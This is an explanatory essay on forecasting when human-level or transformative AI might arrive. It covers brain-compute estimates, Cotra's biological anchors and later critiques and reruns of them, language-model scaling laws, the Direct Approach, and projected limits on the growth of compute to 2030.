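Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He thinks a neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The compute needed to model when each neuron fires, and plausibly to model learning, fits the same range. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of this range because he assumed every connection calculates 200 times a second.

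The method fails if a neuron does something much more complicated than these models allow. One detailed network model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger on the whole, since much of what individual neurons do may be noise or duplication.

Moravec's figure for the retina leaves out its ability to anticipate motion, adapt to changes in lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear. Networks that imitate the retina more fully need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as he allowed, though they may use more than necessary. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds further doubt, because the multiplier ranges from 1,000 to a million depending on whether the scaling is by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy.

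Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

Kurzweil wrote that even large errors in the brain estimate would move his dates by relatively few years. That was reasonable because he expected computing power to double every year or faster. With a doubling time of two years, brain estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 put the arrival of a $1,000 brain equivalent anywhere from 2020 to 2047. The V100 had already reached the lower estimate by 2020.

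### What the match showed

A single H100 reaches the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, but memory matters too. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, at one byte per synapse, while the H100 has 80,000 megabytes of memory. By his figures, the chip is ten times faster than a brain but has less than a thousandth of its memory.

Supercomputers had passed the mark before that. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, above the whole of Carlsmith's main range. Nobody had built a human-level AI by then, so matching the brain's speed was not enough to produce one, unless the brain needs far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely.

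No one has shown that matching the brain's computing power is necessary, either. Carlsmith compares his method to judging how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at the one bridge in town. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, on a small energy budget, and could never start from scratch.

Moravec could fairly answer that Fugaku is a poor test. By 1998 he thought it unlikely that anyone would devote such an expensive machine to imitating a human mind. He expected progress once ordinary researchers had fast computers to experiment on. That version of the third premise has held up better, but it can't be used to predict a date because it doesn't specify how many years researchers would then need to experiment.

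It also leaves out the difference between running an AI and creating one. Developers now create AI by training a model, which requires running it an enormous number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec recognized part of this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. But his date, like Kurzweil's, was for a computer that could run a human-level mind, and training one may require a far larger computer.

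## Estimating the training computation that human-level AI would need

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the computation needed to train a human-level mind instead of the computation needed to run one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much. Transformative AI (TAI) would be powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This differs from smarter-than-human AI, but in much of the debate about the report, people treat its date as a forecast of human-level AI.

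### Six biological anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute AI would need, based on a quantity in biology. Cotra used six and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

The lowest estimate comes from the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs while a baby grows into a productive adult. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the figure about 1,000-fold, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because AI models need far more practice than people do. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience.

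The evolution anchor requires the most computation. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor in that time had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

For the anchors in between, she used a formula:

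**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples**

Three of these anchors assume a neural network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience. Cotra chose this figure, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. The number of training examples the network needs depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and estimated the number of examples from data on existing models.

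She called the length of each example the effective horizon length. Epoch AI explains this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. One word may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, while a model that handles customer service calls might need a few minutes, the length of a call. If a model has to learn how to pick up new skills over months, each example could last months or years.

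Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so going from examples of a few seconds to examples of a year or more multiplies the training compute by roughly ten million. Her median estimates are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons and 10^38 FLOP for long ones.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, one for each of the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and engineers might do something similar. If each example lasts about five years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds) and training uses one example per parameter, the formula gives 10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8, or about 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation gave about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. She doubted this anchor because the same reasoning implied that someone could train a model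 to learn new video games as quickly as people do for about $2 million, and nobody had done it.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium or long horizon | Up to 10^38 | 45% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

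Cotra's probabilities are judgments. She thought there was an 80% chance that the compute for the long-horizon network would be enough, though she could see how someone might put it nearer a third. She favoured the medium-horizon network, whose training examples last hours or days.

She also adjusted her estimates to reflect that no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime estimate and 10% from the short-horizon one.

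### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned the compute requirement into a date by projecting how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed. She estimated the chance of transformative AI being affordable in a given year as the share of her compute estimates that the best-funded project could afford that year.

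Scott Alexander's 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's result as a 10% chance by 2031. The median was about 2050. Half of the probability was on training requirements below roughly 10^35 FLOP, the figure Astral Codex Ten uses in a later article.

Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on the image test but not yet on an AI nobody had built. For the short-horizon network, she assumed that the compute needed would halve only every three years and fall no more than 100-fold in total.

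Ajeya Cotra thought her forecast was too optimistic for years as close as 2025, because developers might have the compute but lack the data or the testing. She also thought it was too pessimistic for years as distant as 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route to human-level AI by then. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who summarised the report on his blog Cold Takes, found it the most informative forecast available but thought its many uncertain assumptions made it less reliable.

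### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this kind of forecast "the trick that never works". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The computation used by brains or by evolution can date the arrival of AI only if AI developers will use computation in a similar way.
2. They won't, because evolution searches blindly, while people have insights and invent new designs.
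3. Nobody knows which design will succeed first, so nobody can work out the exchange rate between its computation and biology's.
4. No date for AI therefore follows from a biological anchor.

Yudkowsky compared this kind of estimate to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on 20 watts, but that does not mean human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply that much power. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake with the brain's computing speed, and that adding the computation needed for training did not fix it.

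Karnofsky answered that computation is a better guide than watts, because AI systems keep improving as developers give them more computation. They had also begun to succeed at vision and speech, which brains evolved to handle, as their computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a reasonable answer to the electricity example, but it doesn't establish how much AI computation is equivalent to a given amount of brain computation.

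Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay debated that problem. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI forecasting, argued that forecasters should focus mostly on compute because it had grown far more than the number of researchers and seemed to explain more of AI's progress. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms, and she saw no reason for the relation between compute and performance to stay the same from one algorithm to the next.

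Chess gives some support to both. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware could have done it with far less than a thousandth. Hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which old software could hardly reach at all, even on modern hardware. An exchange rate between software and hardware that works for one level of ability may therefore fail at a higher one.

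Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. A report from 2020 with a median of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky pointed out that past forecasts follow the rule only loosely, and that his own median, after reading the report, was forty years away. He added that if AI does arrive in the coming decades, people who said "a few decades" in the late twentieth century were not far wrong. Platt's law is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer looks sensible, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

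### An upper bound?

Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report is most useful as an upper limit on how long human-level AI will take. If training a huge network by present methods would work given enough compute, human-level AI should arrive once somebody can afford that training, unless a cheaper method has already produced it. New designs would then make the date earlier, so Yudkowsky's second premise could be true without making the estimate useless.

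Cotra agreed that other routes tended to make her dates too late. But she thought other errors made them too early, and recommended treating the result as a rough central estimate. The 2050 median is therefore a weaker bound than Karnofsky's argument might imply.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-bound reply in his essay. The bound holds only if the method works at all, and he thought it probably did not. He expected that the GPT design of 2020, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be, in which case no amount of compute would be enough. Karnofsky responded that something fairly close to the existing design would probably work, especially with decades of further research.

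Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, can reach human level. Evolution did produce human minds, so it offers a bound that depends less on any particular design, but 10^41 FLOP is so high that Karnofsky took it to imply only about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Even that bound is incomplete, because Cotra's figure covers the animals' nervous systems and assumes that developers will have suitable training data and environments. Simulating a world for the animals to evolve in would take additional computation.

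Events since 2021 have favoured Karnofsky on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander found that progress had continued to follow computation, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected. The largest change was reasoning models, which Alexander thought too small to count. Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had argued that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better, and the first now looks more likely.

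### The parameter that moved the date

A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the report's many anchors and distributions hid how much depended on a single assumption, that Moore's law would keep making computation cheaper. If the trend continues indefinitely, computers will eventually reach any threshold, even the amount of computation needed to rerun evolution. He mentioned almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress deserved little trust, because it relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

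Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was right that one or two parameters controlled the result but wrong to emphasise Moore's law, because the main problem has been algorithmic progress.

The evidence is a comparison that John Crox published in 2025, using growth rates that Epoch AI measured. Astral Codex Ten applies it to Cotra's report and to a later model by Tom Davidson, which assumed similar growth. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. The figure below for forecast training compute is implied by the other two figures.

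| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, even with the large sums companies have since spent on data centres. Developers also lengthened their training runs, which the forecasts had left out. But about three-quarters of the error in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. The image-recognition test was relatively easy by 2020, and researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks.

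Crox's own comparison gives a larger gap, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from improvements in training data, so neither 10.7 nor 12 is exact.

### Working the example

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(3.6) = 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.029 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 11.7 years, around 2032.

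Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives growth of about 8.3-fold a year and a wait of 13 years, so that one parameter accounts for most of the change. The same calculation for the separate anchors gives these waits from 2020:

| Anchor | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime, 10^27 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Genome, 3 × 10^33 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
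| Long horizon, 10^38 | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 32.4 | 17.5 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^14, but at the higher rate developers would reach them less than 14 years apart. Developers would have reached the lifetime anchor around 2024. No AI has yet transformed the economy in Cotra's sense, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as she suspected.

Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Alexander relies on task length when he argues that progress has also ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now complete work that takes people hours. If anything, this supports Cotra's short-horizon case, in which skills learned from short examples carry over to longer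 tasks, though developers now train models on longer problems too.

If effective compute grows a constant 3.6-fold a year, the example gives a date about a decade earlier than Cotra's median. Astral Codex Ten gives that median as 2053, which corresponds to average growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Cotra's forecast allowed for growth to slow, for instance by limiting algorithmic progress for the short-horizon network to 100-fold. At the threefold yearly rate in Epoch's data, algorithmic progress would reach that limit in a little over four years.

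### Davidson's model and the rerun

Davidson's 2023 model accounts for the help AI can give with research before it reaches human level, which Cotra had left out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model starts from Cotra's compute requirement and places an AI that can do 20% of jobs somewhere between the systems of the time and one that can do all jobs. Davidson's best guess was that reaching full human level would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%. In the model, as AI systems cross that gap, they attract more investment and do some of the design work on chips and algorithms, so growth accelerates. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

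Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch's numbers. Crox changed the compute threshold as well as the growth rates, so the correction was less simple than Alexander's description suggests. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. From these figures, Crox lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms.

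| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for growth to slow as data centres became too expensive. His scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

The lower computation requirement brought the forecast forward at least as much as the faster growth did. The requirement now came from a judgment about how much research AI could already do, rather than from biology. Crox admitted this judgment was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

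### Vindication or fragility

Alexander's favourable reading is that Cotra got the difficult parts right. In 2020, few people expected larger training runs to drive the next six years of progress, or thought forecasters could express algorithmic improvements as a multiple of compute. Her framework was clear enough for others to find the faulty number and replace it, and the corrected version gives dates close to those many forecasters now give.

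That agreement is weak evidence, since human-level AI has not arrived and the other forecasters may be wrong too. The less favourable reading is that the model never supported much confidence in its date, because changing one poorly researched number can move that date by twenty years. Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the distribution was too narrow because she used single values, rather than ranges, for the rates at which compute became cheaper and algorithms improved.

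A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a worse problem, that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date around 2050. If Cotra had begun with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter did not accuse her of dishonesty. Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust algorithmic progress, because hardly anyone had measured it. But in 2022, when she revised her median to 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she had plenty of room to adjust other parts of her estimate.

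The record so far supports using trend extrapolation to forecast the growth of compute, but not the date when human-level AI will arrive. Cotra chose a useful quantity to track, and her forecasts of spending and prices were good. Her estimate of how much training compute human-level AI would need remains almost untested. The lifetime anchor has probably failed, but any requirement from 10^31 to 10^41 FLOP is still consistent with what has happened.

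The corrected calculation still assumes that effective compute will grow 10.7-fold a year until about 2032, but Crox expected companies to struggle to finance the current pace beyond about 2030. If growth had fallen back to 3.6-fold a year at the start of 2026, effective compute would reach 10^35 in about 2036 instead.

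## Scaling laws and the growth of computing power

Cotra took her compute requirement from biology. Research on language models offers another link between compute and ability, and researchers can measure this one on the models themselves. As a forecast of smarter-than-human AI, the argument has three premises:

1. The training compute of leading models will keep growing fast.
2. A model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows.
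3. Models with lower loss are more able, and at some level of loss they are smarter than humans.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.3 if the model gave that token a 10% chance, and zero if it gave it a 100% chance.

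### How loss falls with compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law. When they used compute optimally, loss was proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. The model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss.

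"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice for two years before it turned out to be wrong.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They attributed the earlier advice from Kaplan's team partly to how that team scheduled training. Developers shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters during a run, on a schedule fixed in advance, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every model. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a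 run planned to stop at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This was an extrapolation, since Chinchilla's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest in one of the three sets of experiments used to make the prediction.

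Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

**L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28**

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size (N), and the third is the loss added by limited data (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so increasing both size and data tenfold multiplies compute by 100.

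| | Training FLOP | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the size and data | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 times the size and data | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes almost three years.

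The formula itself contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding. The exponent on data was 0.2849, and writing it as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The refitted formula is:

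**L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366**

The new formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a model with ten times the size and data. The original formula predicted 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the lowest loss the new formula allows. The practical advice still holds, and it fits the new formula better. The old formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla.

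Loss falls predictably with compute, but extrapolating the trend far is risky. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the curve bend slightly as models grew, so projections from the smallest models differed from those based on larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues showed that their own laws had to fail. At roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best performance around that point. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, several hundred times the compute at the crossing point. The laws did need replacing, but the crossing point was not a ceiling on AI.

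### What a loss figure says about ability

No point on the loss scale marks human-level ability. A model with a loss of 1.94 is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. For a model with a loss of 1.81, the number is 6.1. It's hard to tell from these figures what the second model can do that the first can't.

Loss is hard to translate into ability partly because it is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose a 2,000-token proof depends on one token, and a better model gives the right token a 90% chance while a weaker model gives it 10%. The better model's loss on that token is lower by 2.2, but its average loss over the proof is lower by only 0.001. This drop is about a hundredth of what the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, though the better model can complete the proof and the weaker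 one usually can't.

Lower loss has generally come with more ability. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. A forecaster would like to know in advance which abilities will come with a further drop of that size.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where predicting an ability by extrapolation looked impossible. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Kaplan's team had already warned that smooth improvement in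 loss might hide apparent qualitative changes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases used all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the answer matched exactly. If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also detected some success in small models that had seemed to have none.

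The reply convincingly explains why the scores jump, but it only partly restores the case for forecasting. People who use a model to do sums want the whole answer to be right, so for them the jump is real. Wei's team had also noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains. A forecaster who tracks accuracy on each step can predict the jump, but only if someone has already built a test for that ability and knows how accurate each step must be, and nobody has either for smarter-than-human AI.

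### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to supply the missing threshold. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose work, even over a long stretch, a trained expert could not tell from a human's. If a model can write a scientific paper that experts can't distinguish from a scientist's, it can presumably do that part of the scientist's job.

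Scaling laws bear on forecasts of smarter-than-human AI because the gap between a model's loss and the floor, the lowest possible loss, measures how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a human's. As an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities of human text reads a human's writing, the natural logarithm of the odds that a human wrote it rises by an average of the gap per token. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes a rise of ln 9, or about 2.2. The original scaling-law formula puts Chinchilla 0.247 above the floor, so the judge needs 2.2 / 0.247, or about nine tokens. Halving the gap would double the number of tokens needed.

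Suppose a model's text must pass as human writing for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long paper. The table gives the training FLOP required if developers scale up Chinchilla's size and training data by the same factor. Human judges are less perceptive than the ideal judge, so the last column gives the figure for a judge who needs 50 times as much text, a factor chosen purely for illustration.

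| | Ideal judge | Judge who needs 50 times as much text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original formula | 10^45 | 10^33 |
| Corrected formula | 10^40 | 10^30 |

The answer depends greatly on the judge and on the fit. With the ideal judge, the model's loss must come within about 0.0002 of the floor, but the corrected fit estimates the floor only to within about 0.03. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* uses this reasoning to suggest a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35. That overlaps heavily with the range Cotra got from biology.

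Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* treats the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) adds that the bound depends on scaling laws continuing to hold. The method's target also falls short of smarter-than-human AI, since a perfect imitator matches the people it imitates. A forecaster needs a further argument that it would surpass the best of them.

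People can accept a model's growth rates and still reject its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from a forecasting tournament into Epoch's model, which still implied transformative AI by 2070. The forecasters themselves gave that less than a 20% chance, so their disagreement must be largely with the model's compute threshold or its assumption that scaling is enough.

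### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws describe models that learn to predict text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. They also let the trained model write out long reasoning before it answers. Both methods can raise a model's scores, but Hoffmann's formula has no term for either. Text-prediction loss is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's ability than it used to be.

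In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a much larger increase in compute than improving it by letting it reason for longer. In OpenAI's benchmark results, 10,000 times more reinforcement training typically matched the gain from 100 times more compute at run time. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started from very little. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a training run, another 10,000-fold increase requires the whole run to grow about as much, which takes almost six years at fivefold growth a year.

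If Ord is right, most further gains from this method will come from longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive. Ord concludes in *How well does RL scale?* that this "lengthens timelines". It also makes an arrival date harder to define, because a model might match an expert on a question only when somebody pays for a lot of computation.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and fitted S-curves to the results. The curves support Ord insofar as they show gains from a given training method levelling off. But some levelling off was inevitable because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't show that models would stop improving on harder problems.

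The record so far is less discouraging than Ord's argument. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Ord can answer that the fast gains came from the cheap early increases, and the index can't yet rule that out.

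### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than the 3.6-fold annual growth in Alexander's comparison with Cotra's forecast. The recent trend is uncertain because companies have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from increased spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth, with spending accounting for about three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take about 17 years instead of a little over four.

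Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which can't continue for long. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and in *Longest training run*, Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs are probably not worth the wait. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

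Leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow no faster than the total.

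### Limits before 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch expected power to be the first constraint, followed by the capacity to make chips. Delays in passing data between chips would not cap a run until 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

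The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At 40% of its peak speed, Hyperion could perform about 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, a sixth of Epoch AI's 2030 estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch's *AI scaling*. At that pace, a site that could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in nine months would open around the middle of 2029, so Epoch's estimate still looks reachable.

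Chip components ran short before a lack of electricity stopped the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks of 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Manufacturers had enough processors.

Data is harder to assess. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, predicts that natural text will run out around when compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029. Developers can reuse text, generate more of it or shift compute to reinforcement learning, but the scaling laws were fitted mostly to fresh human text and don't predict how well those substitutes work.

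Money may be the tightest limit on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings. Once the leading AI companies can no longer increase their share of total compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require total investment to more than double each year. Even doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of current world output. Epoch thinks investors could sustain that only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

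Computing power would keep growing even with a flat budget, because companies would still be adding chips and the chips would still be improving. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute could then grow three to four times more slowly, so that progress on the scale of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. On that view, if AI hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds by about 2030, it might not do so for decades.

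Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It judges that growth in compute, investment, data and power can all continue to 2030. It says the most likely causes of a departure from the trend are supply bottlenecks, the automation of AI research, and changes in how society manages AI, such as a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation.

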